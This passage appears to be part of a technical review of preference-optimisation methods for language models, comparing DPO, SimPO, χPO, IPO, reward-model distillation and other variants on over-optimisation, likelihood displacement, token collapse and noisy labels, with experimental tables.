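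SimPO can still be stable when trained on a fixed dataset if the learning rate is low. Çağatan and Akgün used SimPO to train Pythia 1B on Reddit summaries. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷, it performed well with a suitable γ. At 10⁻⁶, a rate that works for DPO, every SimPO run over-optimised for values of γ from 0 to 2. The log-probabilities of the responses fell to extreme levels, and a larger γ made the problem worse.

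The online counterpart, in which the policy trains on its own responses, was much less stable. It is RLHF with the KL penalty replaced by the entropy bonus divided by the response's length. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, all three Pythia models over-optimised. At 10⁻⁷, the 1- and 6.9-billion-parameter models trained stably, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised with all six values of λ and did not improve on its starting point. Halving that rate did not help. With an ordinary KL penalty, training was stable at 10⁻⁶.

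Çağatan and Akgün attribute the difference to the entropy bonus's lack of a restoring force. A KL penalty is zero at the reference model and grows as the policy drifts away, whereas the entropy bonus grows as the policy's text becomes less predictable. With λ = 0.1, if the average log-probability per token of the policy's own text falls from −1 to −5, the bonus rises from 0.1 to 0.5, so drifting towards noise can improve the objective.

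Several observations fit this account. The bonus shrank in stable runs and grew in over-optimised ones. For the 1-billion-parameter model at the lower learning rate, results were about as good without the bonus, so it was not the source of stability. Reversing the bonus's sign, so that training penalised entropy, prevented over-optimisation in that model at 10⁻⁶ for two values of λ. But it did not prevent it in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, so the sign of the bonus cannot be the whole explanation. Each configuration was run only once, so chance may partly explain why the middle-sized model unexpectedly did worse than both the smaller and larger ones.

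Çağatan and Akgün attribute SimPO's better offline record to the fixed dataset, the target margin and low learning rates. They also suggest that DPO's reference model mainly serves as a margin offline, because its log-probability gap between preferred and rejected responses stayed within a narrow range during training. However, their plot shows batch averages, which vary much less than the gaps for individual pairs. A fixed target margin γ could match the average gap and still be far too large for some pairs and too small for others.

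### A shift that barely changes the margin

Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, looked for changes inside the model that the loss does not measure. Preference training moved the final hidden state, the vector from which the model computes every token's logit, in much the same direction at every position, in both preferred and rejected responses. They call the average movement the common-mode offset.

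To measure the offset's effect, they added it alone to the base model's hidden states and recomputed the average log-probability of each response. The table gives the changes in nats per token. The last column is the average size of the change in the margin, before multiplying by β.

| Model and training | Preferred | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, per-token ranking, driving data | −65.1 | −65.2 | 0.2 |
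| Llama 2 7B, per-token ranking, UltraFeedback | −14.5 | −15.2 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, per-token ranking, UltraFeedback | −26.0 | −27.1 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, per-token ranking, UltraFeedback | −29.2 | −30.1 | 1.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, SimPO, UltraFeedback | −0.23 | −0.26 | 0.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, DPO, UltraFeedback | −0.005 | −0.013 | 0.03 |

In the first four runs, the offset lowered both scores by about 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the margin by only 0.2 to 2.7. Its effects under ordinary SimPO and DPO were tiny by comparison. The large drops in score came with a related loss that ranks responses by their average log-probability per token. For pairs, this loss is SimPO without γ. Li and colleagues mostly used it with β = 0.12, whereas SimPO normally uses a β of 2 or more.

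The small β matters because β determines how far the loss pushes the log-probabilities of the two responses apart. A pair contributes almost nothing to the gradient once its reward margin reaches 5. With β = 0.12, that takes a difference of 42 nats per token. SimPO with β = 2.5 and γ = 1 needs 2.4. DPO with β = 0.1 needs only about 0.3 for responses of typical length, because its reward is a sum over tokens. Adding a reference model to the per-token loss did not prevent collapse, so the reference model is not what protects DPO.

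Under the per-token loss, the offset could make a model repeat one token regardless of the prompt. This happens when the offset raises that token's logit above those of all the tokens the base model would have chosen. Li and colleagues first saw this in Llama 2 7B, which they trained on lists of four responses to driving situations. The trained model picked the best response in 99.5% of unseen lists, yet 96% of its own samples were degenerate, mostly repetitions of the rare token "textt".

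When the training was repeated on 17 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 14 collapsed within six times the original training budget. Twelve of these repeated a single token, and the other two cycled through forms of one word, "collision" or "crash". Two of the three models that did not collapse were trained for only half as long.

Intervention experiments support the view that the offset causes the collapse. Adding the offset to an untrained copy of the model reproduced the collapse, while adding random vectors of the same length did not. Subtracting half of the offset's effect from the collapsed model's logits reduced the share of degenerate outputs from 100% to zero on 60 prompts. This is strong evidence for one mechanism of collapse under the per-token loss, but it does not explain every decline in quality under SimPO.

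### DPO and SimPO with more training

Li and colleagues also trained models with DPO and SimPO on about 15,700 UltraFeedback pairs, using three passes through the data in some runs and nine in others. The table shows how the results changed. The win rate is the share of 300 prompts on which a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored the trained model's response higher than the starting model's.

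| Training | Held-out pairs ranked correctly | Degenerate samples | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Llama 2 7B | 63% → 64% | 3% → 1% | 68% → 66% |
| SimPO, Llama 3 8B after fine-tuning | 67% → 75% | 1.3% → 0% | 63% → 34% |
| SimPO, Llama 2 7B, small adapter only | 67% → 73% | 0.7% → 28% | 7% → 6% |
| SimPO, Llama 2 7B, all parameters | 70% → 76% | 0.7% → 80% | 10% → 7% |
| SimPO, Llama 3.1 8B, all parameters | 78% → 79% | 30% → 86% | 13% → 3% |
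| Per-token ranking with a reference model, Llama 2 7B | 68% → 71% | 99% → 99% | 26% → 17% |

More training improved the ranking and lowered the win rate in every row. DPO's drop in win rate is within the sampling error of 300 prompts, so this experiment does not show DPO over-optimising. Its β of 0.1 and low demand per token may have kept the model close enough to the starting model to avoid over-optimisation.

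The second row is the most relevant to ordinary SimPO. It starts from a fine-tuned model that SimPO's developers released and uses their recommended settings. After three passes, the model beat its starting point on 63% of prompts. After nine, it did so on only 34%, although its ranking had improved by 8 points. A second reward model gave nearly the same figures. None of the later samples repeated themselves, so none counted as degenerate, but they were much less likely under the starting model. Their average log-probability under that model fell from −1.35 to −3.86 nats per token.

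The other SimPO runs started from base models without the usual fine-tuning, so their low win rates are less representative. But DPO won about two thirds of its comparisons when it started from the same Llama 2 base model, so the lack of fine-tuning alone does not explain SimPO's poor results. After three passes, SimPO's output from that model was mostly strings of unrelated words. Adding the offset alone to the base model did not produce such strings, so SimPO has a second way of failing.

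Across 17 Llama 2 runs with different losses and settings, models that ranked held-out pairs more accurately tended to produce worse output. The rank correlation between held-out accuracy and win rate was −0.78 with one reward model and −0.79 with the other. Most of this correlation comes from the difference between two groups of runs. The six runs that used DPO or an extra term that keeps preferred responses likely ranked 63% to 66% of pairs correctly and won 52% to 68% of comparisons. The other eleven ranked 67% to 76% correctly and won 6% to 26%. Within those eleven, the correlation between accuracy and the first reward model's win rates is only about −0.3. Ranking accuracy is therefore a bad way to choose between training methods, but the 17 runs do not establish that every gain in accuracy lowers output quality.

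### What the margin distribution shows and hides

A plot of held-out margins shows which pairs the model ranks wrongly, how widely the margins spread and whether a few are extreme. It can also show that training has stopped improving the ranking. In the driving runs, accuracy levelled off within 300 to 500 steps, while the average margin grew to three or four times its value at that point.

The damage does not start at any particular margin, however. In Li and colleagues' longest runs, a single token began to dominate at margins of 13 to 27 nats per token in OLMo 3 and 44 to 59 in OLMo 2. The damage at a given margin also varied between runs of the same base model. At margins of 12 to 16 nats, 42% to 51% of the displaced probability had gone to one token in ordinary Llama 2 runs, but only 8% to 20% in runs that penalised the offset.

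The shape of the reward distribution is no more reliable as a guide. These studies varied β, γ, the loss, the learning rate and the length of training, each of which can change the whole distribution. None of them changed only how heavy the tails were, so they can't show that heavy tails cause the decline.

If the rewards of both responses fall by the same amount, the margin doesn't change, but plotting the two rewards separately would reveal the fall. Finding out where the lost probability has gone also requires looking at the model's predictions for other tokens. Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs, falling entropy among the k most likely tokens and falling total probability on those tokens. Li and colleagues measured how much of the displaced probability went to the base model's ten most likely tokens. Across the 17 runs, this share had a correlation of 0.74 with one reward model's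 win rates and 0.87 with the other's.

The offset may give an earlier warning of collapse onto a single token. In seven of nine base models, the token that eventually took over was already among the eight that the offset raised most, in one case 1,200 steps in advance. Li and colleagues found this by examining completed runs and have not used it to stop one in progress. The offset would also have given no warning of the fine-tuned Llama 3 model's decline, in which no token took over and only a comparison of fresh responses showed the loss of quality.

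## Do other divergences and bounded targets prevent runaway rewards?

In tests, several changes to DPO's reward or penalty slow or prevent over-optimisation, but no experiment shows that lighter tails are the reason. Some methods give the margin a finite target. Others turn a modest change in probability into a large change in reward, so the loss flattens before the model has moved far. Rewards under this second group of methods can be more extreme than DPO's.

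### The χPO reward

DPO's reward grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio, so a large reward requires an enormous ratio. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, proposed χ²-preference optimisation (χPO), which adds the ratio itself. Writing ρ for π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), the reward is

r(x, y) = β(ρ + log ρ)

The table shows the ratio that produces a given reward under each method at β = 1, ignoring the term that depends only on the prompt.

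| Reward | ρ in DPO | ρ in χPO |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 7.9 |
| 100 | 3 × 10^43 | 95 |

At high rewards, the probability in χPO grows roughly in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially. At low rewards, ρ is negligible next to log ρ, so χPO behaves like DPO.

The formula comes from adding a second penalty to the RLHF objective, the χ² divergence, which is half the average of (ρ − 1)² over the reference model's responses. Repeating the DPO derivation with both penalties gives ρ + log ρ. The KL penalty is still needed because, under the χ² penalty alone, the best policy can give some responses zero probability, and their rewards then can't be recovered from their probabilities. χPO also clips each margin at twice the largest possible true reward, and a pair beyond that limit contributes no gradient.

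### A guarantee based on coverage

A reward learned from the reference model's responses may be wrong about responses that the trained policy favours. Huang and colleagues measure how well the reference model covers a policy by

C(π) = E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

This coefficient is 1 if the two models are equal, and large if the policy favours responses that the reference model rarely generates. Its logarithm is the Rényi divergence of order 2.

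Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the learned reward differences on reference samples. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on the policy's samples is at most ε√C. A penalty of βC grows faster with C than this bound, so the error minus the penalty never exceeds ε²/(4β), and a policy can gain little by exploiting mistakes in the reward.

A KL penalty does not have this property. The first policy in the earlier Pareto table has a C of about 100 but a KL divergence of only 0.0105 nats. If ε is 0.1, the learned reward could overstate that policy's quality by 1.0. With β = 0.05, the χ² penalty is 5 and the KL penalty is 0.0005.

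This argument leads to a bound on how far χPO's average true reward can fall below that of any comparison policy π*. With n preference pairs, a suitable β and constants left out, the shortfall is with high probability at most

V · e^(2R) · √(C(π*) · log(|Π|/δ) / n)

Here R is the largest true reward, V limits the differences between implicit rewards, |Π| is the number of policies that the model can represent, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Only π* needs to be well covered. The corresponding bounds for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy that the model can represent, so one badly covered policy is enough to make them loose.

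The guarantee assumes that the reference model generated the responses, that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the model can represent the best policy under the mixed penalty. The first assumption fails for datasets such as UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many other models. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have a guarantee of this kind if the second fails. The ideal β also depends on C(π*), which nobody knows, and without it the √C in the guarantee becomes C. At R = 3, the factor e^(2R) is 403, and offsetting it would take about 163,000 times as much data.

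They illustrate the difference with a small example, worked through here with specific numbers. The reference model generates a mediocre response 50% of the time (true reward 0.5), a good response 0.5% of the time (true reward 1), a bad response 0.5% of the time (true reward 0) and a worthless response the remaining 49% of the time (true reward 0). The dataset happens to contain neither the good response nor the bad one, and the learned reward confuses the two.

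At β = 0.1, DPO gives the rare bad response a probability of 60%. The mediocre response falls from 50% to 40% and the worthless one almost to zero, so both responses in the dataset become less likely, as in likelihood displacement. The average true reward falls from 0.26 to 0.20. With the same faulty reward and β, χPO gives the mediocre response 93% and the bad one 3%, for an average of 0.47. Raising β helps DPO, but even at the best β, about 0.22, the average is only 0.42, so in this example the form of the penalty matters as well as its strength.

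### A heavier tail than DPO's

χPO allows a heavier right tail under the reference model than DPO does. By the earlier Markov bound, ρ exceeds c at most 1/c of the time under the reference model. At β = 1, a DPO reward can therefore exceed 10 in at most 4.5 of every 100,000 reference samples, but a χPO reward can do so in up to 13% of them.

For example, suppose that ρ exceeds c with probability 8/(27c³) for c above 2/3, so ρ has mean 1 and C is finite. The DPO reward then has an exponential right tail and exceeds 10 about 3 times in 10^14. The χPO reward of the same policy has a power-law tail and exceeds 10 about 6 times in 10,000. The guarantee assumes bounded implicit rewards, which rules out an unbounded tail like this one but still allows rewards well above those that DPO would assign.

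χPO's protection therefore comes from how weakly probability responds to reward, and depends on keeping the matching penalty. Under the mixed penalty with the same β, the best policy for a χPO reward is the policy that defines it. If developers reused the reward with only a KL penalty of strength β, the optimum would be proportional to π · e^ρ, and a response with ρ = 7.9 would gain a further factor of about 2,800 before normalisation. Catastrophic Goodhart could then occur even when training starts from the original reference model, which is impossible with a DPO reward.

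Huang and colleagues call a policy "heavy-tailed" when it leaves substantial probability on many responses instead of concentrating on the highest-scoring one.

### χPO in practice

Huang and colleagues trained Pythia 1B on Reddit summaries and used GPT-4o to compare the results with a baseline. The table gives average win rates over three runs.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
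| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO was far less sensitive to a small β, though it did not remove over-optimisation entirely, since at β = 0.05 its win rate fell by 8 points between the second and fourth epochs.

The same β constrains χPO more tightly than DPO. At β = 0.05, a preferred response reaches a χPO reward of 5 when its log-probability rises by 4.6 nats, whereas DPO requires a rise of 100 nats. The χPO models did stay much closer to the reference model in KL divergence. DPO's win rate peaked after about half an epoch, so stopping earlier would have avoided much of its decline.

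Results from ordinary, short training are mixed. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* compared χPO with DPO on Llama 3.2 3B after one epoch at β = 0.05. χPO scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 (6.9% against 5.8%) but lower on Anthropic HH, where GPT-4 judged its answers better than the dataset's chosen responses in 67% of conversations, against 71% for DPO.

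### Finite targets

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced as a more robust alternative to DPO, sets a target for the difference between the two log-ratios. In the form that Fisch and colleagues give, its loss for a pair is

(log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) − 1/τ)²

With τ = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the log-ratios differ by 10 nats and rises if they move further apart. If annotators label the same pair repeatedly and a share p of them prefers one response, the best difference is (2p − 1)/τ, or 8 nats when p is 90%. With a single label, the target is 10 nats, however close the decision was.

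A fixed target can also make additional evidence counterproductive. Suppose IPO's target is 10 nats per labelled pair, and one label prefers B to A while another prefers C to B. IPO then separates A and C by 20 nats. A third label that prefers C to A should strengthen the ranking, but it sets a target of 10 nats for that pair, so the gap that best fits all three labels is only 13.3 nats. Fisch and colleagues derive the general formula. For ten ranked responses, adding every implied comparison shrinks the gap between the top and bottom from 90 nats to 18.

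IPO did not reliably prevent likelihood displacement or over-optimisation in the experiments described earlier, so a finite target margin is not sufficient protection.

Reward-model distillation, which Fisch and colleagues propose, gives each pair its own target. Developers first train an explicit reward model, then train the policy so that its implicit reward differences match the explicit ones:

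(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − β log(π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) + β log(π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)))²

If the reward model scores two responses at 3 and 1 and β is 0.1, the target difference is 20 nats. The pairs need no preference labels, and developers can compute all the scores in advance. If the pairs cover every possible response, the best solution is also the best policy for that reward model under a KL penalty.

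Distillation moves part of the runaway problem to an explicit reward model. If that model is trained on one label per pair, it uses the same logistic loss as DPO, so the scores that minimise its loss can be infinite too. In practice its scores are finite, and developers can regularise it or stop its training early, separately from the policy, though the policy still learns any errors that remain in the scores.

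### Tests with biased preferences

Fisch and colleagues tested distillation on Reddit summaries with a controlled length bias. They trained an "oracle" reward model on human preferences, used it to relabel the pairs, and later used it to judge the final policies. To control the bias, they selected sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. Without this selection, the oracle preferred the longer summary in 61% of the pairs whose lengths differed clearly.

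When the longer summary was preferred half the time or less, all the distillation methods beat DPO and IPO. The best method in this range distilled from five reward models, each trained on data with a different length bias. For each batch, training used whichever reward model was closest to the policy's current implicit reward. This was often a model with the opposite bias to the policy's training data. Building such an ensemble requires knowing which bias to vary. An ensemble made from different checkpoints of one reward model gave no gain.

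The benefits were small without an artificial bias. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the ensemble method beat the starting model in 65.8% of comparisons, and DPO in 64.2%. In direct comparisons, distillation from a single reward model and DPO won equally often.

The same experiments included pessimistic DPO, the variant that comes closest to penalising the left tail directly. It adds KL(π_ref ‖ π), which reverses the order of the two models in the usual penalty. When this divergence is large, almost all of it must come from responses that training has suppressed. In the earlier numbered example, it is infinite, while the usual KL divergence is only 0.58 nats.

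The added penalty gives the margin a finite optimum. If the preferred response's probability is held fixed and β is 21 times the weight of the penalty, the best margin for a pair is log 20, or about 3.0. Yet pessimistic DPO did no better than the distillation methods, and Fisch and colleagues conclude that the distillation loss itself is important.

### Normalisation penalties

Im and colleagues try to prevent both responses in a pair from losing probability. Let p_w and p_l be the length-normalised probabilities π(y|x)^(1/|y|) of the preferred and rejected responses, and let q_w and q_l be the same quantities under the reference model. The penalty is

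λ · (log((p_w + p_l)/(q_w + q_l)))²

N-DPO adds the penalty to a length-normalised version of DPO, and N-SimPO adds it to SimPO.

Two responses with average log-probabilities of −0.8 and −1.0 per token have normalised probabilities of 0.449 and 0.368, which sum to 0.817. If both averages fall by 0.5, the penalty at λ = 0.1 is 0.025. If the first probability instead rises to 0.55 and the second falls to 0.267, the sum is unchanged, so the penalty is zero.

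This is weaker than preserving the pair's actual probability. In the second case, a preferred response of 100 tokens has become about 600 million times as likely without any penalty. The penalty discourages both responses from becoming less likely together and limits how likely the preferred one can become. But once the preferred response makes up the sum, the rejected response's reward can fall without limit.

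On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the preferred responses' likelihood stayed roughly constant under N-DPO. N-SimPO left the preferred responses about as likely as SimPO did, but made the rejected ones much less likely, so the penalty can widen the left tail of response rewards. The lowest token-level log-ratio rose from −15.1 under SimPO to −9.7 under N-SimPO on OLMo, but barely changed on Mistral (−31.5 to −32.0).

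The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and the average change from the starting model, in percentage points, on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Methods | AlpacaEval 2 | Change on seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | DPO → N-DPO | 23.7% → 25.5% | −2.8 → −1.0 |
| Mistral 7B | SimPO → N-SimPO | 26.3% → 26.1% | −3.3 → −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO → N-DPO | 21.7% → 25.0% | −3.3 → +3.0 |
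| Llama 3.1 8B | SimPO → N-SimPO | 26.7% → 25.5% | +1.1 → +3.7 |
| OLMo 7B | DPO → N-DPO | 9.0% → 9.9% | −1.6 → +0.7 |
| OLMo 7B | SimPO → N-SimPO | 5.2% → 8.7% | −0.7 → −4.8 |

N-DPO improved on DPO in both respects for all three models, while N-SimPO improved on SimPO in at most one respect for each model. N-DPO's relative gain on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama is 15%, less than the figure of over 20% in the paper's abstract.

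It is unclear how much of N-DPO's gain comes from the penalty. When Im and colleagues set λ to zero and kept the length normalisation, AlpacaEval 2 scores fell by 0.7 to 1.9 points. But N-DPO's scores in that comparison differ from those in the main results by 1.9 to 4.4 points, so the penalty's effect is no larger than this unexplained variation.

The penalty also adds a hyperparameter, λ, and developers have to test each value of it with several values of β and the learning rate. The chosen values of λ ranged from 0.025 to 0.1, and the results were not very sensitive to λ. Raising it from 0.025 to 0.1 reduced the average margin on Mistral by 11% for N-DPO and 5% for N-SimPO, and changed ranking accuracy by about 1 point or less.

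Keeping preferred responses likely is not enough to improve the output. Im and colleagues also tested DPO with an added term for imitating the preferred responses, and DPOP, a variant that also aims to keep those responses likely. On Llama, DPO with the imitation term scored 4.1% on AlpacaEval 2 and DPOP scored 15.9%, both below the 21.7% for standard DPO.

### Ensembles without a known data distribution

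Barla and colleagues address the assumption that the reference model wrote the training responses. Their method, PEPO, splits the preference data into separate parts and trains a small DPO-style adapter on each. For each response, it adjusts the adapters' probabilities by prompt and takes the lowest. It then rescales these values to sum to one across responses.

A response therefore gets a high reward only if every adapter gives it one. If a rare, poor response won its only comparison by chance, only one adapter was trained on that comparison, and the others limit the response's reward. The opposite error remains, because a rare, good response that lost by chance keeps the low reward from the one adapter trained on that loss. Before rescaling, taking the minimum can only make the right tail lighter and the left tail heavier than each adapter's.

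The guarantee covers only the tabular case, in which the policy can set each response's probability separately. It also requires many more adapters than the experiments used, such as 59 for a single prompt with 1,000 possible responses and a 5% chance of failure. In the main experiments, two or three adapters worked best, and adding more eventually hurt the 7-billion-parameter models because each adapter had less data.

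Barla and colleagues trained models of 7 to 34 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off, while DPO's rose and fell. The table gives each method's best win rate against its starting model on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with imitation term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

These results used an approximation that combines the adapters token by token, because exact sampling of whole responses is slower. The comparison does not separate the effect of taking the minimum from the general benefit of combining several models. Each adapter also takes fewer training steps per epoch than a single DPO model would.

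### Capping the weights of pairs

Importance sampling changes how much each pair counts. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* multiplies a pair's DPO loss by the product of its two probability ratios, so that a fixed dataset represents the responses that the current policy would generate. The ratios can be huge, so the method caps the weight. (The printed formula takes a maximum, but a cap requires a minimum.)

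The cap applies to the weight, not the reward. If training has lowered the two log-probabilities by 3 and 8 nats, the pair's weight is e^(−11), or about 1 in 60,000, so the pair has almost no further influence. The paper compares this effect to early stopping.

In tests on Reddit summaries with Llama 3.2 3B, the method avoided a decline at β = 0.01, and its KL divergence stayed at about 30 nats. On Anthropic HH, GPT-4 preferred the method's answers to the chosen responses 74% of the time, 3 percentage points more than for DPO. The method scored 6.3% on AlpacaEval 2, between DPO and χPO.

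### Nonconvex divergences

Pipano and colleagues replace the KL divergence with a nonconvex penalty. Their method, SquaredPO, has the reward β(log ρ)/ρ, which appeared earlier in connection with likelihood displacement. This reward peaks at 0.37β when a response has become e times as likely, and falls if the probability rises further.

SquaredPO's reward has no lower limit. It falls much faster than DPO's as a response loses probability, just as χPO's rises much faster as a response gains probability.

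Pipano and colleagues prove that a penalty can prevent displacement only if its lowest point is at a ratio of 1 or more. The lowest point is at 1 for SquaredPO, 0.57 for χPO and 0.37 for DPO. They have not shown that meeting this condition is sufficient, and preferred responses still lost some probability under SquaredPO. However, a histogram of those responses' log-ratios after one epoch shows none of the most extreme falls seen under DPO.

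The table gives the win rates of models trained from Llama 3 8B Instruct against that starting model on held-out Reddit posts.

| Epochs | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO prevented the decline but barely improved on the starting model. All the methods used hyperparameters that are standard for DPO, so tuning might help SquaredPO.

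### Is there a benefit beyond training less?

None of these experiments shows that limiting the tail improves quality, because none compared models that had moved equally far from the reference model but had different tails. In the experiments that varied training length, DPO's best result was about as good as those of the methods with altered rewards. In the Pythia experiments, DPO's best win rate was 0.7 points below χPO's, with standard errors of 2.1 and 1.3 points. In the Llama 3 experiments, it was 0.8 points above SquaredPO's. χPO and SquaredPO are still useful because they reduce the harm from a poor choice of β or stopping time.

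Distillation offers better evidence of a benefit beyond that of training less. Fisch and colleagues used validation data to choose each method's settings, with values of β from 0.01 to 100 for DPO, and to select models during training. DPO could therefore have benefited from a stronger penalty or an earlier stop, but it still did worse than distillation on the biased data. IPO also did worse, even though it has a finite target too, so distillation's gain probably came from the information in the reward models' scores. Importance sampling likewise did better than the other methods at β = 0.1 while moving further from the reference model, but it doesn't limit the reward.

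On Mistral, N-DPO scored 1.8 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2, even though its lowest token log-ratio was much further below zero. This is a counterexample to the idea that quality depends on the most extreme values.

A direct test would be to train one model with a penalty only on token log-ratios below −10 and another with a penalty on all log-ratios, adjusting the penalties until both models reach the same KL divergence. If the first model's responses then scored higher under a gold reward, the improvement could not be due to a smaller overall change.

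## How should training treat pairs with extreme margins?

Training can mostly ignore pairs with large positive margins, because the model already ranks the preferred response far above the rejected one and the ordinary DPO loss gives these pairs almost no weight. No single rule works for pairs with large negative margins, where the model ranks the rejected response far higher. Either the label is wrong or the model can still learn from the pair. Some existing methods favour pairs with large margins, others discard outliers, and one selects the pairs with the lowest margins.

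### Larger targets for larger margins

Sun and colleagues treat a large margin as a sign of a reliable label. Their method, γ-PO, replaces SimPO's fixed target margin with a separate target γ_i for each pair, and it also works with DPO's reward. The loss for a pair with margin m_i is −log σ(m_i − γ_i). Before each update, the method chooses the targets in a batch to minimise

average of −log σ(m_i − γ_i) + τ · KL(p ‖ uniform), where p_i = γ_i / Σγ_j

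The targets must average γ_0, so raising one means lowering others. Lowering a target reduces the loss most for pairs with small or negative margins, so those pairs get lower targets and pairs with large margins get higher ones. A larger τ keeps the targets closer together.

In the published settings, the targets hardly differ between pairs. At the minimum, the log of a pair's target, log γ_i, equals a constant minus (γ_0/τ) · σ(γ_i − m_i). Since σ lies between 0 and 1, the highest target in a batch can exceed the lowest by a factor of at most e^(γ_0/τ). With Sun and colleagues' values, the largest possible difference is 1.5% for Mistral, 2.5% for Gemma 2, 4% for Llama 3 and 10.5% for Qwen2.5. A pair's target also rises more slowly than its margin, so its weight in the gradient still falls as the margin grows.

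Sun and colleagues connect their method to label smoothing, which treats each label as wrong with probability ε. The smoothed loss is (1 − ε) times the usual loss plus ε times the loss for the reversed label. Setting it equal to the γ-PO loss gives

ε ≈ (γ_i − γ_0) · σ(γ_0 − m) / [log(1 + e^(m + γ_0)) − log(1 + e^(γ_0 − m))]

They conclude that γ-PO smooths the labels of small-margin pairs more. But the formula, which matches the losses of the two methods, gives a negative ε for a pair with a small positive margin and a target below γ_0. For example, ε is −0.023 when m = 0.2, γ_0 = 0.4 and γ_i = 0.39. Matching the gradients instead gives an ε of 0.002. This fits their interpretation better, because lowering a target and smoothing a label both reduce a pair's weight. The two methods still differ at large margins. With ε = 0.1 and no target margin, the label-smoothing loss is lowest at a margin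 of 2.2, whereas the γ-PO loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

The average improvement of 4.4% reported for γ-PO is relative, not in percentage points. It compares γ-PO, applied to SimPO, with the best competing method on each of three scores for four models. Averaged over the same three scores, γ-PO beat SimPO by 2.1 points on Mistral, 3.0 on both Llama 3 and Gemma 2, and 5.8 on Qwen2.5.

Such small differences between targets are unlikely to explain gains of this size, but tuning may explain part of them. For example, Sun and colleagues used an average target of 0.15 for γ-PO on Mistral but tried no target below 0.3 for SimPO. Their test with randomly reversed labels doesn't show that γ-PO is more robust to wrong labels. If it were, its lead over SimPO should have grown when labels were reversed, but on Mistral the lead was 2.1 points with the original labels, 1.4 with 10% reversed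 and 1.6 with 20%.

### Filtering by distance from the average

β-DPO treats both ends of the distribution as outliers. As described earlier, Wu and colleagues keep 80% of each batch and favour pairs whose margins are close to the average. They estimate the mean and standard deviation with moving averages, so the filter follows the distribution as training changes it.

The method also adjusts β for each batch:

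β_batch = β_0 · [1 + α · (mean margin of the batch − running mean)]

With β_0 = 0.1 and α = 0.5, a batch whose mean margin is 1 above the running mean gets a β of 0.15. Wu and colleagues chose this rule after comparing the original Anthropic HH pairs ("low-gap") with the version mentioned earlier, in which a Pythia model wrote the rejected responses ("high-gap"). Increasing β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from about 43% to 33% on the low-gap data but raised it from 7% to 31% on the high-gap data.

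The full method improved the win rate on Anthropic HH for three sizes of Pythia model:

| Method | 410 million parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.2% | 51.5% |
| With batch-level β | 27.2% | 55.2% |
| With filtering | 29.0% | 53.4% |
| With both (β-DPO) | 30.2% | 57.1% |

For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 42.8% to 48.7%. Filtering helped the smallest model more, while adjusting β helped the largest one more.

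Setting β separately for each pair worked much less well. On a mixture with 40% high-gap pairs, DPO won 29.2% of comparisons, batch-level β won 34.9% and pair-level β won 16.8%. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to outliers, because a pair with an extreme margin gets an extreme β. Averaging over a batch limits the effect of any one pair.

Another of their experiments suggests that pairs at the negative end of the margin range cause most of the harm. They sorted each batch by gradient size and removed either the 20% of pairs with the largest gradients, the 20% with the smallest, or 10% from each end. Removing the largest gradients worked best. Those pairs tend to have low or negative margins, and Wu and colleagues suspect that many of them have reversed labels.

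### A redescending loss

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, propose a loss that reduces the influence of extreme-margin pairs without removing them. They use the influence function from robust statistics, which measures how fast the trained parameters change as the share of wrong labels rises from zero. In DPO, a loss is redescending if the influence of a wrongly labelled pair falls to zero as its margin goes to minus infinity.

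The DPO loss isn't redescending, because the logistic factor σ(−m) in a pair's weight approaches 1, not zero, as the margin m falls. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that IPO and three DPO variants designed for noisy labels aren't redescending either.

Their method, Hölder-DPO, uses the implied preference probability p = σ(m) and minimises the average of

−(1 + a) · p^a + a · p^(1 + a)

The exponent a is 2 by default. (Fujisawa and colleagues call it γ, but it is unrelated to SimPO's target margin.) Differentiating the loss gives each pair a weight of a(1 + a) · p^a · (1 − p)². As the margin falls, p^a approaches zero, and so does the pair's influence, provided the gradients of the log-probabilities stay bounded. With a = 2, the weight is largest at a margin of zero and is the same for margins of m and −m.

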